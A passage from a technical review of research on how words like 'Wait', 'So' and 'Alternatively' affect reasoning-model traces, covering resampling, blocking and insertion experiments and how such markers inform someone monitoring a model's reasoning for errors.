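Suppose the model finds its error in 40% of the sentences it writes after "Wait" and in 10% of those it writes after "So". Suppose it then reaches the right answer 90% of the time if it has found the error and 10% of the time otherwise. The chance of a right answer is

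$$0.4 \times 0.9 + 0.6 \times 0.1 = 42\%$$

after "Wait" and

$$0.1 \times 0.9 + 0.9 \times 0.1 = 18\%$$

after "So". The choice of word makes a difference of 24 percentage points. Yet deleting "Wait" from a finished sentence has no effect in this example, because the chance of success depends only on whether the sentence found the error.

Deletion experiments, including those on hand-edited traces, test $P(\text{right} \mid m, s)$. Kou and colleagues' comparison of "Wait," with "Next," bears on the other factor, $P(s \mid m)$. How much the word matters in practice depends on what the model would write instead. Yu and colleagues found that models can still verify their work when they can't write the usual markers, so models may often start a check with other words. The token-swap test by Li, Kang and colleagues combines both factors because it replaces a token and has the model rewrite everything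 after it.

The deletion and resampling results come from different models, and nobody has combined the two methods on one trace. Researchers could take a "Wait" sentence that resampling had identified as decisive and compare the effects of deleting only the word "Wait" and of forcing a different opener, then letting the model write a new sentence.

### Insights, tangents and one important word

Other resampling studies show how closely the decisive moments in a trace match the markers. Bachmann, Jiang and colleagues (2026) defined the potential of a partial trace in *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning* as the chance that the model reaches the right answer by continuing from there. They estimated it from 128 continuations at each point and looked for three patterns in correct traces on AIME 2024. An insight is a sharp rise in potential, a tangent is a sharp fall, and a late spike is a rise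 at the end after a long flat stretch, which usually means a lucky guess.

| Model | Reasoning model | Insights | Tangents | Late spikes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | no | 40% | 5% | 20% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | no | 62% | 9.5% | 14% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | no | 46% | 33% | 6% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | no | 37% | 40% | 5% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | yes | 55% | 41% | 10% |
| Qwen3-32B | yes | 36% | 18% | 0% |

Bachmann and colleagues say that reasoning models go on more tangents, perhaps because they abandon a right answer to explore alternatives. Their AIME results don't clearly support this, since both Llama models had more tangents than Qwen3-32B. The pattern is clearer on MATH-500, where the reasoning models had tangents in 35% and 40% of correct traces and the other models in 11% to 23%. If the explanation is right, some of the tangents should follow sentences that begin with "Wait" or "Alternatively".

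The researchers didn't break the results down by the opening word of each sentence, and the measurements behind the table are too coarse for that breakdown. They measured only 15 points per trace, so each interval in a long trace could contain dozens of sentences.

Bachmann and colleagues also looked closely at individual traces, mostly from Qwen2.5 models. The insights in these traces were mathematical, such as noticing that a problem is symmetric in $x$ and $y$ or that a number's binary digits determine the exponents. Some rises in potential were harder to explain. In one trace, it jumped at the word "corresponding". Without that word, the model tended to continue with unnecessary calculations and end up with wrong values. They suggest that the word commits the model to writing out the values it needs.

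This is the kind of effect that people attribute to "wait": a single word with little content of its own changes what the model does next. Here the word is not a discourse marker, and it helps by making the model get on with the solution, not by making it reconsider. It is only one example, but it suggests that researchers who test a fixed list of markers will miss some of the words that steer a trace. (Qwen2.5 models rarely write "wait", so these traces couldn't show much about that word in any case.)

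In another experiment, Qwen3-0.6B solved more AIME 2025 problems when it started from the first 20% of a trace by Qwen3-32B. The beginnings of traces from OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B also helped. Qwen3-0.6B received only the text and had to compute its own hidden states. Much of the useful progress must therefore be in the words rather than in anything the original model had stored at particular positions.

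### The same opening with different effects

A long geometry solution in *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (Du, Hoyle and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference between a marker and its sentence. One step began "Alternatively, maybe I made an error in the problem setup." It didn't change the model's chance of reaching its final answer, which was correct. A later step began "Alternatively, maybe my error is in the coordinate assignment for point A." It led the model to find a sign error and raised that chance from about 52% to 94%. Both steps open with the same two words, but only the second suspicion was specific and correct.

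Du and colleagues measure importance as an advantage, a quantity from reinforcement learning:

$$A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$$

Here $V(s)$ is the chance of success when the model continues freely from the text $s$, and $Q(s,a)$ is the chance after it adds step $a$. "Success" can mean reaching the correct answer or, as in most of their analyses, reaching the same answer as the original trace. In the geometry example, the advantage of the later step is 0.94 − 0.52 = 0.42.

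They chose advantage partly because of two weaknesses in the divergence used for *Thought Anchors*. The divergence doesn't show whether accuracy rose or fell, so a change from 50% right to 90% scores the same as a change from 50% to 10%. It can also be large when a step only shifts the model from one wrong answer to another, which leaves the share of right answers unchanged.

To separate real changes from sampling noise, Du and colleagues looked for lasting jumps in the success rate. They called a step consequential if they were at least 95% confident that it had changed the rate by more than 10 percentage points. For Qwen3-1.7B with thinking mode off, about 2% of steps met this standard, and the share was lower with thinking mode on. Because so few steps are consequential, a typical "wait" step in a long trace is unlikely to be.

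In correct responses, steps that managed uncertainty were consequential relatively often, with or without thinking mode. This supports the *Thought Anchors* result with different models and a different measure. But with thinking on, computation was also among the types of step most often consequential, whereas Bogdan and colleagues found that it had little counterfactual importance. Model size could explain the difference. A 1.7-billion-parameter model makes more arithmetic errors, so completing a calculation correctly may improve its chances of a correct answer in a way it wouldn't for a 14-billion-parameter model.

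Du and colleagues also tested whether other models could find the consequential steps by reading the trace. Qwen3.6-27B, the best model they tried without special training, did better than chance but fell far short of the best score possible given the noise in the data. Fine-tuning models for the task helped a lot on incorrect responses. Of the top 0.5% of steps the fine-tuned models flagged on familiar benchmarks, 55% to 60% were consequential in incorrect responses, but only 8% to 16% were in correct ones. Part of the success on incorrect responses may come from an easy cue, since the consequential step there is often the one that states the final answer. If models that can read the whole text do this badly, an opening word alone must be a poor guide to which steps matter.

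Some traces contain no consequential step by this measure. Du and colleagues gave Qwen3-1.7B 100 everyday moral disputes, with and without a hint about what an expert thinks. A consequential step appeared in 58% of responses without the hint but only 15% with it, because the model was nearly certain to follow the hint from the start. Any second thoughts in the other 85% of hinted responses made no lasting difference to the verdict.

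### Steps the model would have taken anyway

A step can have a low advantage even when the model can't do without it. Suppose a model checks its work in 95% of continuations, gets the right answer 80% of the time when it checks, and never gets it otherwise. Its chance of success is 0.95 × 80% = 76% before the check and 80% after it. The check's advantage is only 4 percentage points, well below the threshold for a consequential step.

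Du and colleagues accept that advantage and necessity can differ, but one of their conclusions overlooks this. With thinking on, the chance of success was high from the first step onwards in 61% of responses, up from 24%. They conclude that thinking mode helps mainly because the model has effectively solved more problems before it begins. But those chances come from continuations in which the model goes on to reason at length, so a high chance shows that the model will probably succeed, not that it already knows the answer or could skip the reasoning.

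The same problem affects markers. Cheng and colleagues found that models are often nearly certain to write one after proposing an answer. Resampling will then mostly produce the same kind of sentence, so the original will show little advantage over the resampled ones, however much the model needs it. Bogdan and colleagues address this in principle by comparing the sentence only with different ones, but if 95 of 100 continuations begin in much the same way, only five are left to compare. Preventing the model from writing the usual sentence gives a much larger sample of what happens without it.

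## Blocking and inserting markers during generation

Researchers stop a model from writing a word by changing the scores it uses to draw the next token. If $\mathcal{B}$ is the set of blocked tokens, the new score of token $v$ is

$$\tilde z_v = \begin{cases} -\infty & \text{if } v \in \mathcal{B} \\ z_v & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Since $e^{-\infty} = 0$, a blocked token has no chance of appearing, and the remaining tokens divide its probability in proportion to their own probabilities. If "Wait" had a 60% chance, "So" 30% and "But" 10%, blocking "Wait" raises "So" to 75% and "But" to 25%.

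Some experiments subtract a fixed penalty from a token's score instead. A penalty of 5 divides the token's odds by $e^5$, or about 148. That cuts a 60% chance to 1%, but a 99% chance only to 40%, so a model that was almost certain to write "Wait" may still do so.

Unlike deletion, blocking makes the model write a new continuation. Blocking also applies to every use of a word, so blocking "let" to prevent "let me check" also prevents "let x be the number of apples".

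### Blocking the words found at information peaks

In *Demystifying Reasoning Dynamics with Mutual Information*, Qian and colleagues blocked the words they had found at information peaks and tested the models on mathematics problems. Accuracy fell sharply as they blocked more of these words, but blocking the same number of other, randomly chosen tokens had little effect. They concluded that the words are crucial to reasoning.

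The random-token control is weaker than it looks. These models have vocabularies of more than 100,000 tokens, most of which never appear in a mathematics solution. If the random tokens came from the whole vocabulary, blocking them would have changed almost nothing. A fair control would block words the model writes about as often as "So" or "Let".

Accuracy also didn't fall steadily as Qian and colleagues blocked more words, and sometimes it rose. They noticed that a model that couldn't write "Wait" might write "But wait" instead, because lower-case "wait" is a different token. They take the fluctuations as further evidence that the words matter. But they always chose the most likely token, so each problem got only one answer, and with only 30 problems in AIME 2024, some fluctuation would occur anyway.

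### NoWait

Wang, Feng and colleagues (2025) found the opposite in *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"! Removing Thinking Tokens Improves Reasoning Efficiency*. Their method, NoWait, blocks 17 words, including "wait", "hmm", "alternatively", "but", "however", "check" and "again". They listed every token in each model's vocabulary that contains one of these words, then removed unsuitable matches such as "Ohio" (which contains "oh") from the list by hand. A model therefore can't get around the block by writing "But wait".

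The table shows accuracy without and with NoWait, averaged over five runs, and the change in length.

| Model | AMC 2023 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 91.3% → 95.5% (−30%) | 73.3% → 71.3% (−16%) | 66.7% → 68.0% (−31%) |
| Phi4-Reasoning-Plus | 90.0% → 96.0% (−28%) | 70.0% → 69.3% (−26%) | 59.3% → 62.7% (−23%) |
| Qwen3-32B | 97.5% → 96.7% (−13%) | 81.3% → 83.3% (−16%) | 66.7% → 64.4% (−14%) |

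No AIME difference exceeds one problem out of 30, so that test shows no clear loss or gain. The models could write up to 32,768 tokens, about twice their average length on AIME, so the limit probably had little effect on the results.

Wang and colleagues give a headline reduction in trace length of "up to 27%–51%", but on these text problems the reduction was 13% to 31%. The larger figures come from Kimi-VL, a model that reads images, whose accuracy also fell more. On one visual benchmark, EMMA-mini, its traces became 60% shorter and its accuracy fell from 34.8% to 27.5%.

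Skipping the reasoning lowered accuracy far more than NoWait did. When the researchers prompted the same three text models to answer without thinking, their accuracy on AIME 2025 fell to between 20% and 40%. With NoWait, the models still reasoned and checked their work. In one example, Qwen3-32B discarded an invalid solution and substituted its answer into both original equations. Without NoWait, it worked through essentially the same algebra five times.

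### How confident models are in "wait"

Ding, Chen and colleagues argue in *Do Thinking Tokens Help or Trap?* (2025) that markers often trap a model in pointless checking. They collected 6,023 responses from R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B and found twice as many markers in wrong responses as in right ones. Problem difficulty may explain this, because *Stop Unnecessary Reflection* (2026) found that DeepSeek's distilled models, GPT-OSS and Qwen3-Thinking use more reflection words on more complex problems.

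Ding and colleagues also report that the model gave "wait" an average probability of 0.88, which they call overconfidence. They measured this only where the model wrote "wait", in the 100 responses that used the word most. That selection raises the average. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of writing "wait" at half of all sentence endings and a 10% chance at the other half. The average probability is 50% over all endings, but 82% over those where the word appears. Also, a high probability is overconfidence only if "wait" is a bad choice there.

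The counts also seem inconsistent. An average response reportedly contained 106 markers, 37% of them "wait", which suggests about 39 uses of "wait". But the 100 responses with the most "waits" contained only 492 in total, or about five each.

Blocking provides a more direct test. Ding and colleagues blocked eight markers, including "wait", "but", "however" and "okay", with a limit of 8,192 tokens.

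| Benchmark | Accuracy | Average length |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 79.2% → 77.7% | 3,760 → 2,547 |
| OlympiadBench | 43.0% → 43.8% | 5,992 → 4,081 |
| Minerva | 29.3% → 27.7% | 4,821 → 2,392 |
| AIME 2024 | 21.8% → 20.1% | 7,410 → 5,694 |
| AMC | 55.4% → 57.2% | 5,812 → 3,956 |
| AIME 2025 | 20.4% → 18.8% | 7,277 → 5,053 |

The paper reports that average accuracy rose by 0.1 points, but averages calculated from the six scores fall from 41.5% to 40.9%. Either way, the change is small given that the traces were about a third shorter.

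Blocking may do more harm than the results show because of the length limit. Before blocking, responses to AIME problems averaged more than 7,200 tokens, so many must have reached the limit. Ding and colleagues report that excessive reflection and cut-off responses caused 86% of failures before blocking and 37% afterwards, which means that the share from other causes rose from 14% to 63%. If the total number of failures stayed about the same, the model finished more often after blocking, but many of the newly finished answers were wrong.

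### Prompt suppression and token suppression

Yu and colleagues carried out the most detailed test, on R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B and its 7-billion-parameter counterpart. They tried two methods:

- Prompt suppression asks the model to use formal, objective language and avoid the listed words.
- Token suppression blocks the words during generation. If a word consists of several tokens, it blocks only the last one, so a model can begin "Alternatively" but has to end it some other way.

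The benchmarks were BIG-Bench Hard and MMLU-Pro, two broad tests of reasoning and knowledge, along with AIME 2024 and GSM8K. The researchers report pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ responses is right. If each response to a problem has an independent chance $p$ of being right, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

In each cell below, the three percentages are for no suppression, prompt suppression and token suppression.

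| Model | Benchmark | pass@1 | pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | BIG-Bench Hard | 28.0 / 33.1 / 28.5 | 64.5 / 81.3 / 64.2 |
| 1.5B | MMLU-Pro | 7.7 / 9.4 / 8.9 | 37.8 / 43.4 / 38.8 |
| 1.5B | AIME 2024 | 15.1 / 6.7 / 10.1 | 35.3 / 40.0 / 36.3 |
| 1.5B | GSM8K | 78.6 / 78.2 / 75.6 | 95.9 / 96.0 / 95.1 |
| 7B | BIG-Bench Hard | 63.7 / 61.6 / 66.0 | 90.9 / 91.1 / 91.5 |
| 7B | MMLU-Pro | 38.7 / 32.7 / 41.5 | 70.1 / 70.2 / 72.0 |
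| 7B | AIME 2024 | 21.6 / 23.3 / 23.4 | 48.1 / 46.7 / 58.8 |
| 7B | GSM8K | 91.2 / 87.7 / 89.5 | 97.3 / 98.0 / 98.3 |

Token suppression raised pass@1 on both general benchmarks for both models, but lowered it on GSM8K for both models and on AIME for the smaller model. At pass@16, it matched or beat ordinary generation in most cases. Yu and colleagues conclude that the markers aren't always necessary and that blocking them makes correct solutions easier to reach with repeated sampling.

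The pass@16 results need careful interpretation because random guessing can score well. MMLU-Pro questions have up to ten options, and 16 random guesses among ten would include the right answer 81% of the time. Many BIG-Bench Hard questions have fewer possible answers. A method that only makes the model answer more often, or vary its answers more, will raise pass@16 on these tests. The 1.5B model's 7.7% on MMLU-Pro is below what guessing would give, so many of its responses probably contained no usable answer.

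The limit of 4,096 tokens may be one reason. A method that shortens responses helps more of them finish, even if it makes the reasoning worse. Here is an invented example:

| | Finish within the limit | Right if finished | Score | Score with no limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Markers allowed | 70% | 80% | 56% | 71% |
| Markers blocked | 90% | 65% | 58.5% | 63.5% |

The last column assumes that half of the unfinished responses would eventually have been right. Blocking appears to help in this example, even though it lowers the score by 7.5 points when the model has enough room to finish.

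The AIME results for prompt suppression are also less reliable than the others. Yu and colleagues say they averaged five runs, but all eight scores correspond to whole numbers of problems out of 30, which would be very unlikely for averages. They probably come from a single run.

### Comparison with blocking ordinary words

Yu and colleagues used a better control than Qian and colleagues did. They blocked either a fixed list of 35 ordinary words, such as "small", "first" and "value", or a list matched to the markers by frequency, with words such as "that", "which" and "from". In all eight combinations of model and benchmark, pass@1 was higher with the markers blocked than with either control list blocked. For the 7B model on BIG-Bench Hard, it was 66.0% with the markers blocked, 61.5% with the fixed list blocked and 64.9% with the frequency-matched list blocked.

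So blocking these markers hurts performance less than blocking ordinary words does. But some of the benefit of blocking markers is not specific to them. On MMLU-Pro, blocking any of the lists raised both models' scores above what they were with nothing blocked. Disturbing the models' wording may have led to shorter responses or more readable answers.

The banned markers also include words like "I", "we" and "let". This makes the small losses more impressive, but it also means the experiment can't isolate the effect of "wait".

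### Reflection without the blocked words

Yu and colleagues used GPT-5.4-mini to sort responses by whether the model checked its work before reaching an answer, afterward, or not at all. On GSM8K, blocking the words turned almost none of the 7B model's reflective responses into unreflective ones. In one response, the model reached a contradiction and wrote "There must be a mistake in my understanding" before rereading the problem.

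By contrast, prompt suppression, an instruction to avoid markers, turned many of the same model's reflective GSM8K responses into unreflective ones. Yet on MMLU-Pro it sometimes increased the use of "wait", perhaps because the prompt itself contained the word.

### Why the results conflict

The experiments differ in almost every respect that could matter.

| Study | Words blocked | Model and training | Benchmarks | Token limit | Control | Accuracy |
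|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qian and colleagues | peak words, such as "So", "Let", "Wait", "Since" | mostly distilled | mathematics | not given | random tokens | falls sharply |
| Wang and colleagues | 17 reflection words | three models with reinforcement learning | mathematics | 32,768 | none | about the same |
| Wang and colleagues | the same 17 | distilled Qwen3, 4B to 14B | mathematics | 32,768 | none | falls on hard problems |
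| Ding and colleagues | 8 markers | distilled, 1.5B | mathematics | 8,192 | none | about the same |
| Yu and colleagues | 35-entry list | distilled, 1.5B and 7B | mathematics and general | 4,096 | random and frequency-matched words | mixed, small changes |

The word lists are probably the main reason for the conflict. Qian and colleagues' filtered list of 15 peak words includes "So", "First", "Then", "Since", "Therefore", "If" and "To", which are on none of the other lists. A model needs words like these to state an assumption or draw a conclusion, whether or not it is reconsidering anything. *CALM* (2026) supports this explanation. In its tests, suppressing reflection words such as "Wait", "Alternatively" and "Hmm" preserved accuracy, while suppressing connective words lowered it.

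How a model was trained may matter too. Wang and colleagues found that the distilled Qwen3 models lost more than 5 points on AIME 2024 and more than 12 on AIME 2025, while Qwen3-32B, which was trained with reinforcement learning, held steady. They suggest that distilled models depend on the structure of the traces they learned from, and that blocking the keywords breaks that structure. But the distilled models were also smaller, at 4 to 14 billion parameters, so size could explain some or all of the difference.

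If distilled models do depend on markers, the two studies of R1-Distill-Qwen models should have found larger losses. An obvious explanation is that both studies set short output limits, so finishing more often could offset worse reasoning. That can't explain NoWait's results on the larger models, which had plenty of room to finish.

An experiment to settle the conflict would separately block three lists of words in a distilled model and a reinforcement-learning model of the same size: reflection words, connectives, and ordinary words that the model writes as often as the markers. It would repeat each test with limits of 4,096 and 32,768 tokens and count unfinished responses separately from wrong ones. If the choice of blocked words explains the conflict, blocking connectives will do the most harm at both limits. If the length limit matters, blocking reflection words will look better at 4,096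 tokens than at 32,768. If distillation creates dependence on markers, blocking them will harm the distilled model more than the other one when both have enough tokens to finish.

### Forcing the model to continue

The opposite intervention, inserting markers, became popular in January 2025 with s1, a method by Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues. When the model is about to end its reasoning, s1 adds "Wait" so that the model continues. This lets researchers use more computation on a problem without retraining the model.

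Later tests were less encouraging. *CyclicReflex* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared s1 with ordinary generation on three distilled models and four mathematics benchmarks. Using s1 made responses longer in all 12 comparisons but lowered accuracy in eight. On AMC 2023, the 1.5B model wrote 76% more words with s1, and its accuracy fell from 63% to 45%.

Qian and colleagues had better results with a similar method. When the 8B Llama model finished, they added a peak word and let it continue. On GSM8K, the ordinary model stopped improving once it had 1,024 tokens, while the extended version kept improving. On AIME 2024, the extended version did worse at some intermediate limits but better beyond 6,144 tokens. By then, however, the ordinary model had often finished and left the extra tokens unused. The comparison shows that more reasoning can help, but not that adding a marker is the best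 way to get it. The added words also included "So" and "To", so any benefit isn't specific to reflection.

The choice among reflective words seems to matter little. *Believe Your Model* (2026) describes a method that inserts a word when the model's confidence drops sharply. Average accuracy over five benchmarks was 67.1% with "wait", 66.9% with "Wait", 66.8% with "Hmm" and 66.9% with "Alternatively". The comparison didn't include a neutral opener.

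One "wait" may also make others more likely. Ding and colleagues inserted the word into 100 responses that had none, and its probability over the next 20 positions rose about a hundredfold. But its probability may have been tiny to begin with, since the original responses didn't contain it. A hundredfold rise from 0.001% would still leave it at 0.1%, so this result alone doesn't show that one "wait" sets off a loop.

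### Raising and lowering markers on a schedule

*CyclicReflex* alternates between encouraging markers and discouraging them. It adds the following amount to the score of every reflection token at position $t$:

$$\delta(t) = A\left|\,4\cdot\frac{(t - C/4) \bmod C}{C} - 2\,\right| - A$$

$A$ sets the strength of the adjustment, and $C$ sets the length of its cycle in tokens. With $A = 3$ and $C = 400$, for example, the adjustment rises from 0 to +3 at token 100, falls to −3 at token 300 and returns to 0 at token 400. At its peaks and troughs, it multiplies or divides a marker's odds by about 20.

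Accuracy rose in all 12 combinations of model and benchmark, with little change in length. The 8B Llama model went from 42% to 53% on AIME 2024 and from 81% to 90% on AMC 2023. The AIME gains are roughly one to three problems each, but the consistency across models is harder to dismiss. It is also surprising, because the schedule doesn't depend on whether the model has just made a mistake. If markers helped only by flagging particular errors, the schedule should not work this well. Perhaps alternating between the two keeps the model from getting stuck in checking or in a single approach.

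Fan and colleagues also tested TIP, an earlier method that applies a constant penalty to markers. It appeared to help on hard MATH-500 problems and hurt on easy and medium ones. But they had sorted the problems by how long the model's original answers were and how many reflection words they contained. Some problems would have ended up in the hard group because of one unusually long, failed attempt, and a second attempt would tend to go better with or without TIP. The same effect in reverse could explain the losses on easy problems.

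Their test of error correction is more informative. They took 50 problems that the 7B Qwen model had got wrong, gave the model part or all of its failed reasoning, and had it try again five times. TIP lowered accuracy and *CyclicReflex* raised it, and the advantage grew as the model received more of the failed reasoning. In one example, the failed reasoning gave the sum of the digits of 97 as 8, and with *CyclicReflex* the model checked the sum and found the error. So penalising markers may do little harm on average but still make it harder for a model to recover from a mistake.

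### Forcing "So" or "But" at the same point

Whether a marker helps may depend on how the reasoning is going. In *PathCal*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this by stopping R1-Distill-Qwen-7B partway through its reasoning and forcing the next word to be "So" or "But". They let the model continue many times and measured the share of right answers. They grouped the stopping points by how often the model succeeded without a forced word.

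| Benchmark | Success without a forced word | After "So" | After "But" |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | up to 25% | 7.1% | 10.0% |
| MATH-500 | between 25% and 75% | 57.5% | 50.3% |
| MATH-500 | 75% or more | 97.6% | 97.7% |
| AIME 2024 | up to 25% | 4.8% | 10.5% |
| AIME 2024 | between 25% and 75% | 58.8% | 52.5% |
| AIME 2024 | 75% or more | 89.7% | 89.1% |
| AIME 2025 | up to 25% | 8.2% | 7.1% |
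| AIME 2025 | between 25% and 75% | 36.8% | 47.1% |
| AIME 2025 | 75% or more | 95.4% | 96.3% |

This is the most direct evidence that a single marker can change the answer, because the preceding text is identical and the model writes everything after the forced word. The choice of marker made a difference of 6 to 10 percentage points when the outcome was uncertain, but almost none when the model was already likely to succeed.

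At the uncertain points, though, "So" did better on two benchmarks and "But" did better on the third. Some of these differences could be noise, because random variation is also largest when success rates are near 50%. The results support the claim that markers matter most when the outcome is uncertain, but they don't show which marker to prefer.

*PathCal* nevertheless favours continuing. At each token it adds up the probability of continuation words such as "So" and "Therefore" ($C_t$), and a weighted total for competing words such as "But", "However" and "Alternatively" ($B_t$). It then computes, apart from a tiny constant in the denominator,

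$$g_t = \frac{4\,C_t B_t}{(C_t + B_t)^2}$$

$g_t$ equals 1 when the two totals are the same and approaches zero when one is much larger than the other. If both are 0.4, $g_t$ is 1, but if they are 0.75 and 0.05, it is about 0.23. When $g_t$ is high and the competing words are close to or ahead of the continuation words, *PathCal* raises the scores of the continuation words and lowers those of the competing ones.

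Jiang and colleagues report that this rule preserved or improved accuracy on six benchmarks and usually shortened responses. On AIME 2025, however, the rule pushes the model towards "So", even though choosing "But" at uncertain points led to more correct answers. The rule measures competition between words, which may not match uncertainty about the final answer.

They also penalised individual markers throughout AIME 2025 traces. Accuracy rose when they penalised "but" or "however", stayed close to the original when they penalised "wait", and fell sharply when they penalised all the markers together. A model may be able to replace one missing marker with another, but struggle when the alternatives are missing too. *UPAIR* (2026) intervenes more selectively, changing the scores of reflection words only after it classifies a trace as stuck.

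### Whether the text after a marker changes the answer

Even if a model needs markers to start checking, those checks may rarely change anything. *First Try Matters* (Kang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) examined 3,427 traces from each of eight reasoning models on five mathematics benchmarks. The researchers used another model to find every sentence that reached a possible answer, and people judged 94% of a sample of these selections correct. They treated the text between one possible answer and the next as a reflection.

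More than 90% of reflections repeated the previous answer or, if the wording differed, gave another correct one. Usually fewer than 2% corrected a wrong answer. The text after the first possible answer made up 17% to 48% of the tokens, depending on the model, but raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points. This agrees with the finding that models often propose the same answer several times.

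The gain is small partly because the first answer is often right. If a model's first answer is right 75% of the time, a gain of 3.5 points corrects 14% of its errors. That may be worth the extra tokens on an important problem. The models also reflected more on easy problems than on hard ones, where there was more to correct.

Kang and colleagues measured only reflection after a complete answer. They counted a "Wait" in the middle of a calculation as part of the first try, even if the model caught an error there. On harder problems the first answer came later in the trace, so more of the useful checking could have happened before their measurement began. Their result is good evidence that repeated checks of a finished answer add little, but it is weaker evidence about checks of unfinished work.

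d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, looked at changes of strategy during the reasoning itself. Across more than a million traces from three subject areas, such changes were rare, seldom improved accuracy and didn't become more frequent with training. The researchers conclude that these changes are symptoms of unstable reasoning and not a built-in way of correcting errors.

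That conclusion is hard to establish from spontaneous changes alone, since a model may change course mainly when it is already failing. d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro avoided this problem by triggering changes at points of high entropy, which reliably improved accuracy. Reconsidering may therefore help even if models seldom do it at the right time, though the extra reasoning alone could explain the gain.

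## What a marker tells someone monitoring the reasoning

A monitor is a person or model that reads a trace to judge what the reasoning model is doing. Researchers can block a marker or rerun a trace hundreds of times, but a monitor usually sees each trace once and has to interpret the markers already in it. Monitors look for ordinary mistakes as well as unauthorised actions, according to the *Technical primer* (2026), an introduction to the subject from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI).

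A monitor could take a "Wait" as a sign that the model has just made an error, that its final answer will be wrong, or that it is changing its mind about the answer. These don't always occur together. In the 20-bit trace, the first "Wait" followed an error. The model then confirmed the wrong answer but eventually found the right one.

### Errors in the preceding steps

Kou and colleagues tested whether markers follow errors. For each problem, they took a series of correct steps and made a copy that contained one arithmetic error. They had the model continue both versions and recorded whether a marker appeared within two sentences. The hit rate $H$ is how often a marker followed the version with the error. The false-alarm rate $F$ is how often one followed the correct version. Two standard measures from the study of perception combine these rates:

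$$d' = z(H) - z(F) \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[\,z(H) + z(F)\,]$$

Here $z(p)$ is the point on a standard bell curve with a share $p$ of the values below it, so $z(50\%) = 0$, $z(84\%) \approx 1$ and $z(16\%) \approx -1$.

The first measure, the sensitivity $d'$, shows how well the marker separates errors from correct steps. It is zero if the marker is equally common after both. The second, the criterion $c$, is lower when the model writes the marker more readily, whether or not there is an error. Suppose one model writes "wait" after 84% of errors and 16% of correct steps, and another after 50% and 2.3%. Both have a sensitivity of 2, but the criterion is 0 for the first model and 1 for the second, which writes the word less often.

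The table shows the results for "wait" in the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-3 model, before and after its RL-Zero training.

| | Base model | After RL-Zero |
|---|---|---|
| "Wait" after an error | 47.1% | 73.7% |
| "Wait" after correct steps | 19.9% | 25.4% |
| Sensitivity | 0.77 | 1.29 |
| Criterion | 0.46 | 0.01 |

Reinforcement learning strengthened the link between markers and errors, although Kou and colleagues had predicted the opposite. The trained model wrote "wait" more often overall, but the increase was much larger after errors.

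Even so, most "waits" would be false alarms if errors are rare. If $e$ is the share of steps that are wrong, the chance that a "wait" follows an error is

$$P(\text{error} \mid \text{wait}) = \frac{eH}{eH + (1-e)F}$$

Suppose one step in 20 is wrong. Out of 1,000 steps, 50 are then wrong and 950 are right, and the test's rates would give these results:

| | Base model | After RL-Zero |
|---|---|---|
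| Wrong steps followed by "wait" | 24 | 37 |
| Correct steps followed by "wait" | 189 | 241 |
| Chance of an error if "wait" follows | 11% | 13% |
| Chance of an error if it doesn't | 3.4% | 1.8% |

In the trained model, the chance of an error rises from 5% to 13% when "wait" appears, which makes the word useful but far from conclusive evidence of an error. The absence of the word is also informative, and training made it more so.

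These percentages depend on how often the model goes wrong. If one step in five were wrong, a "wait" from the trained model would coincide with an error 42% of the time. If only one in 50 were wrong, the figure would be below 6%. The model's accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 52% to 85% during RL-Zero, so its steps were presumably wrong less often afterwards. A "wait" could therefore have become weaker evidence of an error even though its sensitivity had improved.

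The results differed when the model had been fine-tuned before reinforcement learning. The next table compares the models before and after reinforcement learning, counting any of about a dozen kinds of marker, including "hmm", "actually" and "but".

| Model | Sensitivity | Criterion |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3 7B, RL-Zero | 0.57 → 1.09 | 0.11 → −0.24 |
| OLMo-3 7B, fine-tuned first | 0.82 → 1.02 | −0.14 → −0.19 |
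| OLMo-3.1 32B, fine-tuned first | 0.97 → 0.86 | −0.20 → −0.05 |

In the 32B model, the criterion rose, although Kou and colleagues had predicted before seeing the data that it would fall there too. So we can't assume that reinforcement learning always makes a model quicker to write markers.

The test covers only planted arithmetic errors. A model may be less likely to detect its own errors, because it assigned them enough probability to write them. Errors of method or logic may also prompt fewer markers than arithmetic errors do.

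### Wrong final answers

A trace can contain errors that the model later corrects, so a marker that follows errors needn't predict a wrong final answer. Hwang and colleagues looked at whether markers predict wrong answers by comparing the average probability of words after paragraph breaks in correct and incorrect traces. The problems came from AIME 2024, GPQA-Diamond (the hardest part of GPQA) and MATH-500. Each cell below gives the number for correct traces first, then the number for incorrect ones. A dash means the word is not among the ten they list for that model.

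| Word | R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | QwQ-32B |
|---|---|---|
| "Therefore" | 4.1% / 1.6% | 7.6% / 3.6% |
| "So" | – | 5.6% / 3.7% |
| "The" | 5.0% / 3.1% | 5.5% / 8.5% |
| "Alternatively" | 3.7% / 9.0% | 7.8% / 17.8% |
| "Wait" | 15.4% / 25.8% | – |

In both models, "therefore" is associated with right answers and "alternatively" with wrong ones. "The" is associated with right answers in one model and wrong answers in the other, although both are derived from Qwen2.5-32B. The word lists were similar for distilled models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, so Hwang and colleagues think training data matters more than model size.

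An example shows how far problem difficulty alone could account for the gap for "wait". Suppose a model attempts 100 easy problems and 100 hard ones. It gets 90 of the easy ones right and 30 of the hard ones. The average probability of "wait" is 10% on easy problems and 30% on hard ones, regardless of whether the attempt succeeds. Then the average over correct traces is

$$\frac{90 \times 10\% + 30 \times 30\%}{120} = 15\%$$

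and the average over incorrect traces is

$$\frac{10 \times 10\% + 70 \times 30\%}{80} = 27.5\%$$

These figures are close to the real ones for R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, but in this example "wait" indicates only that a problem is hard, not which attempts at it will fail.

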